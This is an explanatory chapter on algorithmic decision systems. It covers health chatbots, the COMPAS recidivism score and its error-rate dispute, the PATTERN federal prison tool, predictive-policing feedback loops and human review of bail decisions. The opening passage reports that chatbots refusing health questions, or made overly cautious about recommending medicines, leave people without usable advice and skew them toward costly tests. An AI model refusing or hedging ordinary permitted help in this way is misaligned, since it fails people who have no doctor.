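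A chatbot that refuses health questions also causes harm, particularly to people who have no doctor or cannot afford one. If it only tells them to see a doctor, they may be left with no usable advice. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month.

Their own trial gives this argument some support. People who used chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as those who used other methods, so taking the chatbots away would not have improved those decisions. Removing them might have helped people identify their condition, since the control group did so more often. But the trial tested 2024 models, and a ban today would also remove any benefit that newer ones provide. Purpose-built tools can help too. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) in 2 Minute Medicine, patients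 were less uncertain after using a symptom checker and made more appropriate use of health services.

Caution can distort advice even when a chatbot does answer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in which randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot when they booked appointments. The researchers suggest that because developers train chatbots to be cautious about recommending medicines, patients may arrive at the hospital inclined towards diagnostic tests instead. Tests cost money and can produce false alarms.

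Chatbots can give health advice to people who have no doctor, which is a good reason not to ban them from giving it, but companies should still test them. People without a doctor are the least likely to have a bad answer corrected, so trials should include them and compare the chatbot with what they would otherwise use, which may be a search engine or nothing.

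## COMPAS and the dispute over unequal errors

Defendants have no say in whether a court gives them a risk score. The best-known of these scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product from Northpointe, an American company that now trades as equivant. It rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

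COMPAS is a statistical instrument, much closer to the pneumonia team's logistic regression than to a large modern model. Soon after an arrest, staff fill in a questionnaire of more than 130 items, partly from official records and partly from the defendant's answers. Race is not one of the questions. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, the developer of COMPAS, says that most of the items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

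Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The public argument was about its reoffending score, which did not match that decision well. Northpointe designed the score to predict a new offence within two years, whereas a bail judge needs to know whether the defendant will return to court and avoid offending until the trial. COMPAS includes a separate score for failing to appear in court.

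### ProPublica's comparison of errors

That argument began with *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in which the American news organisation ProPublica called the software biased against Black people. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

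The reporters counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. After they removed people with too little follow-up, 7,214 remained. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

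The table shows the results for Black and white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the score misses, or 100% minus the sensitivity.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% (1,901) | 39% (966) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
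| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Northpointe objected that a threshold of 5 was too low, but the relative gap was wider when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. COMPAS also has a score for violent reoffending. Only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime, and its false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

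Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova compared defendants who had no new arrest and found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

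The 1-to-10 score was only moderately accurate for anyone. It correctly predicted which of two defendants would reoffend sooner about 66% of the time, slightly below the 68% Northpointe had reported in its own study.

### Northpointe's reply and a mistake in the data

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge does not yet know who will reoffend, and so needs to know how often people with a given score do. On this measure COMPAS performed similarly for the two groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Other critics checked calibration, the test that the care-management score passed for cost and failed for illness. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race.

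ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered with a different statistic, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag raises the odds that someone will reoffend. A flag multiplied the odds by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. This means that a flag added less information about Black defendants, who started from a higher base rate of reoffending. ProPublica concluded instead that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one, but by its own figures, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants.

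Both sides also used a faulty data set. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had correctly dropped people scored after April 1, 2014 who had no new arrest, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept 998 people scored after that date who had been arrested again. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The reoffending rate falls to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%, respectively.

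The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the mistake added only people with one. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had much the same scores as other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its mistake. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the difference in predictive value grows from four percentage points to six. Northpointe had analysed the same data without noticing the mistake, as had many of the researchers who used the data set to test ideas about fairness.

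### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, so pN of them will have a new arrest. The score correctly flags a share of these equal to 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. At a PPV of 75%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore:

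pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's original counts fit this identity, as they must:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, or 45%
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235, or 23%

Suppose the COMPAS score had a predictive value of 63% and a false negative rate of 28% for both groups. The second and third factors would then be identical, but the first would differ because the groups' base rates differ. The false positive rates would be about 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants.

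If two groups have different base rates and a score has the same predictive value for both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups. The only useful exception is a score that never flags anyone wrongly. The result applies to any method of prediction, from a judge's hunches to a neural network. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result at about the same time for calibrated scores that do not use a threshold.

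The theorem allows for a smaller gap than the one in Broward County. If the predictive value were 80% for both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 28%, the false positive rates would be 19% and 12%. Better prediction would thus shrink the gap from 18 points to 7, though criminologists have found it hard to predict reoffending that well. The theorem also takes the recorded base rates as given, and it does not establish which measure should matter to a court.

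Chouldechova considered how to equalise the errors. If Northpointe kept the predictive values equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. A court could instead use a different threshold for each race and accept unequal predictive values, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases. But the court would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which American courts seldom allow.

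### Which measure matters

The best argument for comparing false positive rates is that wrong flags can cost people their liberty. Chouldechova worked out what happens if a court gives everyone with a flag a harsher penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is:

(harsher penalty − lighter penalty) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

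If a flag added 60 days to a jail stay, for example, then among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, Black defendants would spend about 13 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants. This difference would exist even if flags were equally reliable for both races.

However, a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people on trivial charges, and that all of them got low scores and were not arrested again. The Black false positive rate would fall from 45% to 29%. Nobody with a high score would be better off, and 1,000 more people would have been arrested. A county that judged its scoring system by this rate alone could seem to become fairer by policing Black neighbourhoods more heavily.

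The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more general case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and enter one of two rooms at random. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the forecaster ignores the rooms.

Suppose each person in two rooms holds a coin, and an algorithm predicts heads for every coin that is more likely than not to land heads. Room A has 50 coins with an 80% chance of heads and 50 with a 20% chance, while room B has 50 with a 60% chance and 50 with a 40% chance. On average, 50 coins in each room land tails. The algorithm wrongly predicted heads for 10 of those 50 in room A, a false positive rate of 20%, and for 20 of the 50 in room B, a rate of 40%. The people in room B have no reason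 to complain of unfairness, because their coins were harder to predict. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. The predictive values also differ, at 80% and 60%, so the example counts equally against the measure that Northpointe preferred. Of the standard statistical criteria, Hedden thinks only calibration within each group might be necessary.

The example is convincing within its limits, but a court is in a much worse position than the forecaster because no defendant has a label that gives their true chance of reoffending. A score may be less informative about one group because its developers collected worse data on that group or never tested which questions worked for it. Either is a reasonable ground for complaint. Unequal false positive rates are a good reason to look for such causes, though they do not prove that a score is unfair.

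A calibrated score can also discriminate. If a county ignored defendants' own records and scored each of them by the average reoffending rate of their neighbourhood, the score would be calibrated by race as long as those averages were accurate for both Black and white residents. It would still rate a person with a clean record as dangerous if they lived in a neighbourhood with a high reoffending rate. Neither Northpointe's figures nor ProPublica's therefore settled whether COMPAS was fair or biased.

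Chouldechova's penalty formula suggests that courts can reduce the harm without settling the dispute. The theorem limits how far anyone can close the gap in error rates, but a court can choose what happens to flagged defendants. If they get a text reminder before their court date instead of a jail cell, a wrong flag does them very little harm. Some agencies already use risk scores to decide who gets extra help.

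### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Both sides used new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that in 2015 police solved 46% of the violent crimes and 19.4% of the property crimes they knew about. Many people counted as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught, and some of those arrested had done nothing wrong.

This would matter less if the errors fell evenly. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 75% of the offenders in group A and 50% of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. A model that accurately predicts arrest will rate group A as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. As with the care-management score, testing the model against the same records will not reveal the problem.

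In Broward County, such a difference could undermine Northpointe's defence. The recorded reoffending rate was 59% among flagged white defendants and 63% among flagged Black defendants. If police were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, these figures would understate reoffending more for the white defendants. The predictive values could then be similar for arrest but different for crime. The data cannot show whether this happened, and retraining a model on police records can make such distortions worse.

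Criminologists have no second measure of crime as good as the blood tests that auditors could use to check the care-management score. Convictions exclude some baseless arrests, but they still depend on whom police arrest. Surveys in which people report their own offences don't depend on arrests, but people may lie, and a court cannot link an anonymous survey to a defendant's score. Arrests for serious violence probably depend less on where officers patrol than arrests for drug possession do, which is one reason to look at violent reoffending separately.

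### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. A COMPAS report rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the report when imposing a six-year prison sentence.

Loomis appealed, arguing that relying on the report violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could check how the scores were calculated. Loomis also objected that the scores were based on statistics about other people and took sex into account.

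In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers on the questionnaire and that the judge had other grounds for it. The court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS because this made the predictions more accurate. ProPublica's data supports that point. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate version for women, and 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men.

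The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and require them to explain what other factors support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, that Wisconsin had not yet validated the tool on its own population, that some researchers have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need regular monitoring and updating. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

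The warnings are a weak guardrail because they contain no numbers. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about minority offenders cannot tell whether to adjust a Black defendant's score, or by how much. Even a judge who knew all of ProPublica's figures would struggle to decide, because a flagged Black defendant in Broward County was slightly more likely to have a new arrest than a flagged white one. Warnings also depend on judges responding sensibly to scores, which is a separate question.

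Secrecy also makes outside research harder. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in Science Advances that a simple formula based only on a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending in the Broward data about as accurately as COMPAS. They described COMPAS as using 137 facts about each person. The company, equivant, called this highly misleading, saying that most of the 137 were not inputs to the risk score, and objected that the researchers had not tested their formula on a separate population. It may well be right on both points. But if equivant had published its formula, outsiders would not have had to guess at the inputs. A county would also still want to know why it should pay for a secret score if two facts predict reoffending nearly as well.

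Courts also need local validation, because disclosing the formula would not show whether it works in a particular place. In a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, cited by ProPublica, Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found that for most of the tools, only one or two studies had tested accuracy in the United States, and the tools' developers had often run those studies. Broward County did better than most. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues at Florida State University, 2010) examined the county's use of the score six years before ProPublica's article.

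A validation study needs to report errors for each group as well as overall accuracy, which was nearly the same for Black and white defendants in Broward County. It should cover more than two groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) uses ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with others and presents evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. That study was possible only because Florida has strong open-records laws and ProPublica published its data.

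### PATTERN, the federal prison score

The federal prison system adopted more of these guardrails than Wisconsin did. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk score for federal prisoners and to review it every year for accuracy and racial neutrality. The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), is simple enough to work out on paper. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending.

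The scoring guide is public. On the men's general scale, a 27-year-old gets 28 points for his age and another 16 if he has five criminal history points. His total of 44 is medium risk. A high school diploma takes off 2 points and four completed prison programmes take off 9, which lowers his total to 33, or low risk.

Openness has already helped improve the tool. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), an independent review of the data and code found mistakes in how the tool was scored and built. The Justice Department rebuilt it and adopted the current version in April 2022.

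The 2024 review covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The table shows results for men on the general scale and counts those rated medium or high risk as flagged. The outcome is a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

| | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% |
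| Positive predictive value | 66% | 72% |

The false positive rates are similar to those for COMPAS, but Northpointe's defence does not apply here, because flagged Black men reoffended less often than flagged white men. The impossibility theorem also accounts for only part of the gap. If PATTERN's predictive value and false negative rate for each group matched its figures for all men (68% and 30%), Chouldechova's identity would give false positive rates of about 33% for Black men and 25% for white men. Different base rates would therefore explain a gap of 8 points, but the actual gap is 22.

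The National Institute of Justice also compared men with the same score. On the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, a gap that had grown since earlier reviews, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The violent scale instead understated Black men's risk by 4.9 points relative to white men. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, the general scale overstates Black men's risk relative to white men by more than 6.6 points.

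The agency calls this disparity its leading concern about PATTERN. The department has changed the thresholds, which reduced the tool's racial impact. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is also working with the University of California, Berkeley, on using convictions instead of arrests as the label. When the review appeared in 2024, nobody knew when the conviction data would be ready.

A wrong flag can keep someone in prison longer. Prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who remain at minimum or low risk earn 15. As the court explains in *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), prisoners at medium or high risk cannot use their credits to shorten their sentences. They can ask for the credits to be applied towards a transfer to pre-release custody or supervised release by the warden, who can override the score.

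The yearly reviews have been less regular than the law requires. In January 2026, the newest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was from August 2024. Everyone in that review had left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the researchers calculated their scores from old records. The next review was supposed to be the first to include people who had lived under the system. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn tested the tool in a 2025 academic journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, but two of the three also worked as government consultants on the official reviews.

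Poor records are another problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that the Bureau does not keep accurate data on who takes part in its programmes. Since completed programmes can take up to 12 points off a man's general score, a prisoner whose records are missing could miss out on a lower risk rating as well as credits. The Bureau accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the credits and programmes.

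Prisoners may still find it hard to get a court to correct a score. In a 2026 case before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, a prisoner named Cloud argued that a recalculated PATTERN score would allow the use of credits towards early release. Unlike Loomis, Cloud could see how many points each answer was worth. But a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the petition, partly because it was premature and partly because the court could not review a PATTERN score in a habeas case, the usual way for prisoners to challenge their detention.

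## Predictive policing and data that police create

Police records also feed software that helps decide where officers patrol, and the patrols then add to the records. This software, known as place-based predictive policing, forecasts which parts of a city will have the most crime during the next shift. The best-known American product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010.

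PredPol's model is a short statistical formula borrowed from earthquake research. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that Los Angeles tested. The software divides the city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates a crime rate for each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from a year of records. Each earlier crime in the box, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the risk of another, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the extra risk fades. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected crimes a day at first and half that a week later. The 20 boxes with the highest rates go on a map, and officers visit them when they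 have time between calls.

### How a forecast can feed itself

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the department forecasts more crime in the district with more records and sends its only patrol there, and the patrol finds and records one crime. After 30 days the count is 41 to 10. After a year it is 376 to 10, and the first district appears to have 97% of the crime. Every record is accurate, but no patrol visited the second district that year. The forecast would score perfectly if tested on the new records, because every new incident is in the district it picked.

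In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a gentler rule that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime. They modelled the records as balls in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, patrols that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

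When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers and luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 11 red and 10 black, district A's share of patrols has about a one in three chance of ending up below 42% or above 63%.

When the rates differ, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

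n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n is the number of balls of each colour and λ is the chance that a patrol finds a crime. The district with more crime gains both because each patrol finds more there and because more records bring more patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols tends towards 100%. A proportionate share would be 52%.

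That proof is about the very long run. With rates this close, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would typically have to grow to many billions of balls before B got 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster when the rates are further apart, or when the software drops old records so that each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data from two areas of Oakland, California. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

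"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding some of the incidents that patrols find, in proportion to how often they visit each area. If neighborhoods A and B have equal crime but A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, patrols might find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The department would discard 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, leaving nine from each. In simulations, this brought the urn model's estimates back to the true crime rates and moved the estimates from PredPol's algorithm near them.

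The correction assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. It also needs some patrols in every district. In the 11-to-10 example, it would stop the first district's lead from growing, but police would still never visit the second.

### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which applied PredPol's published algorithm to the city's police records of drug crime. Drug crime is useful to study because a national health survey measures drug use without relying on the police. Lum and Isaac combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each area.

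Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. When the researchers ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it mostly picked places that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

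Lum and Isaac then increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm would have sent officers, to simulate extra patrols finding more offences. The gap between predicted crime rates in targeted areas and elsewhere kept widening.

Critics pointed out that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the point applied to any model trained on uncorrected police records. About 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The widening gap in the second simulation also does not depend on the estimates of drug use.

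The result depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers assumed. No officer followed these forecasts, so the study cannot show what PredPol did to any real city. But it does show that, as with the care-management score, leaving race out of the formula does not protect against bias when the records are skewed.

### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested a crime-prediction algorithm on real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose boxes on a map where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. A random draw decided which map officers would get, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The researchers estimated that, over 510 days, patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimate for the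 analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than the trial's random draw suggests. It comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and nobody randomised that time. On days with many crimes, officers are busy answering calls and have less time for the boxes, so crime could look lower on heavily patrolled days even if the patrols prevented nothing.

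The randomised comparison between the algorithm's maps and the analyst's showed little difference in crime. In the Foothill division, which had 62 days of each kind, there were 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. Five of the paper's seven authors were also founders or board members of PredPol.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, concede that the trial cannot show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. They mainly compared the shares of arrests that involved Black, Latino and white people on algorithm days and analyst days, and found no significant difference. Arrests were about twice as high inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but crime was also roughly twice as high there, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

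The trial is reasonable evidence that switching from an analyst to the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed in the short term. It cannot show that either method was fair, because the analysts also worked from police records. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were already biased, and they had no data on stops and searches. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the two maps alternated at random and drew on the same growing set of records, so a loop would have affected both.

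The Oakland and Los Angeles findings are compatible because victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, while officers find much of the drug crime themselves. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system forecasts arrests, or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

### How often the forecasts were right

Independent tests of accuracy are rare because vendors seldom release their predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes one, based on 23,631 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type reported in that place during that shift. The reporters excluded the few predicted locations that officers had visited, so patrols deterring crime does not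 explain the low rate. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day.

Mohler and colleagues reported much higher figures. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on days when officers had the other map, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes, against 2.1% for the analyst's and 1.0% for boxes placed at random. But 4.7% is a sensitivity, the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, while The Markup's figure is a positive predictive value, the share of boxes that had a crime. The 4.7% was 46 crimes in about 4,680 boxes, so at most 1% of the Los Angeles predictions were correct.

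A low figure is unavoidable when the target is one city block on one shift. A department needs to know whether the software beats a map it could draw for free. Mohler and colleagues found that the algorithm outperformed maps of crimes from the previous three or seven days, but it used a year of data. In Southwest, 62% of its boxes were still in the same place 30 days later, which suggests that a plain map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well.

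Evidence on crime reduction is also limited. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2026 overview by an American think tank, reports that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Shreveport built its own model, so the result does not apply directly to PredPol. Taylor, Ratcliffe and Fisher (2020) reviewed another randomised trial and warned that such small areas have too few crimes for a trial to detect an effect reliably. A 2024 review cited by R Street screened 161 studies of place-based prediction, and only six met its highest standard.

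### Ways to break the loop

The simplest guardrail is to train only on crimes that the public reports, not those that officers find on patrol. Training on both kinds of record also helps. In Ensign and colleagues' Oakland example, giving them equal weight lowers the busier area's long-run share of patrols from 100% to about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. However, their simulation of PredPol showed signs of runaway feedback even when the data included many public reports.

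Crime reports from the public also have gaps. According to The Markup, victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier government study found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and wealthier ones. Forecasts based on these reports could therefore exaggerate differences in crime between neighbourhoods. There may be hardly any reports of drug possession.

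Another guardrail is to send some patrols to places chosen at random and learn from what they find. This would help measure crime in the neglected district in the two-district example, but it works poorly for city blocks. In Southwest, a random box had a reported crime on about one shift in 500, and an officer parked there might not have seen it. Random patrols make more sense across whole districts, where officers would find enough crime to compare.

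Outside audits need both the predictions and a log of where officers went. The Markup (2021) got the predictions only because reporters found them on an unprotected server. The predictions disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across 38 cities and counties. When the reporters asked the 38 departments for patrol data, only two provided any, and only Plainfield provided more than a day's worth. A city could require both sets of records in its purchase contract for the software.

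Departments can also respond to a forecast without sending a patrol. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, which links crime to features of a place such as bus stops and liquor stores, and found that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. Local groups turned some lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organisation used the findings to decide where to build. Such responses produce no arrests, so they add no new police records to the next forecast.

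In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The European Union bans predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone, which leaves most place-based forecasts untouched. A ban removes the software's appearance of neutrality, but commanders still have to decide where to send patrols. If they use a map of past arrests, the same feedback loop can occur without an algorithm.

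### Who still uses it

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the city's police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Plainfield also stopped using it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, though it already owned HunchLab, another predictive policing company. R Street found that by 2026 stand-alone products had largely receded in the United States, but vendors had built prediction into broader police software.

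American police forces have also abandoned programs that flag individuals. Chicago's "heat list" scored residents on their risk of being involved in violence, as either a shooter or a victim. An evaluation of its first version found that it did not reduce gun violence, and that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. Chicago shut it down in 2019. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people flagged by a program, including children. The sheriff's office permanently ended the program in a 2024 legal settlement and admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

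Britain, by contrast, is planning more predictive policing. In 2025 Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 British police forces that had used predictive systems, 32 of them to forecast or profile places. That August, the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a crime map for England and Wales, due to be fully working by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders.

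The project entered its second phase in April 2026, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026). The map will show, street by street, where knife crime, theft and other offences are concentrated, and local pilots will try to cut targeted crime by 30%, starting with knife crime. Police learn about many concealed knives only by searching people, so a map of possession offences would partly show where officers already search. Hospital records of stab wounds would be a better check on the forecasts, because people with serious wounds usually need treatment even if no patrol was nearby.

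## Human review by bail judges and Detroit detectives

Police commanders can ignore a crime map, and judges can ignore a risk score. Many governments treat this freedom as their main protection against a bad model, assuming that whoever receives a wrong output will notice and overrule it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court rulings that call for some form of human review of government software. The European Union has since made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

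Bail decisions are a good test of human review because researchers have estimated how well a model would do without a judge and studied what judges do when they get a risk score.

### What a model could add to bail decisions

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and may require a cash deposit, or bail, as a condition of release. These hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). In that time the judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court.

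In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied whether a machine learning model could make better bail decisions than judges. They used 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and fitted a model that combines many decision trees. They estimated that if the model chose whom to release, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. They also estimated that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while narrowing racial gaps in jailing.

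*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, traces the gains to how judges handled risk. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous.

Judges see things that never enter the records, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, which might have given them an advantage over the model. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to copy a typical judge's decisions using only the recorded facts. It did better at reducing crime than the judges did. If what judges saw in court had improved their predictions on average, a copy without that information should have done worse.

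### The missing outcomes of people in jail

All these estimates face a problem called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions hide the outcomes a bail score is meant to predict, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date. The pneumonia researchers had a similar gap in their records.

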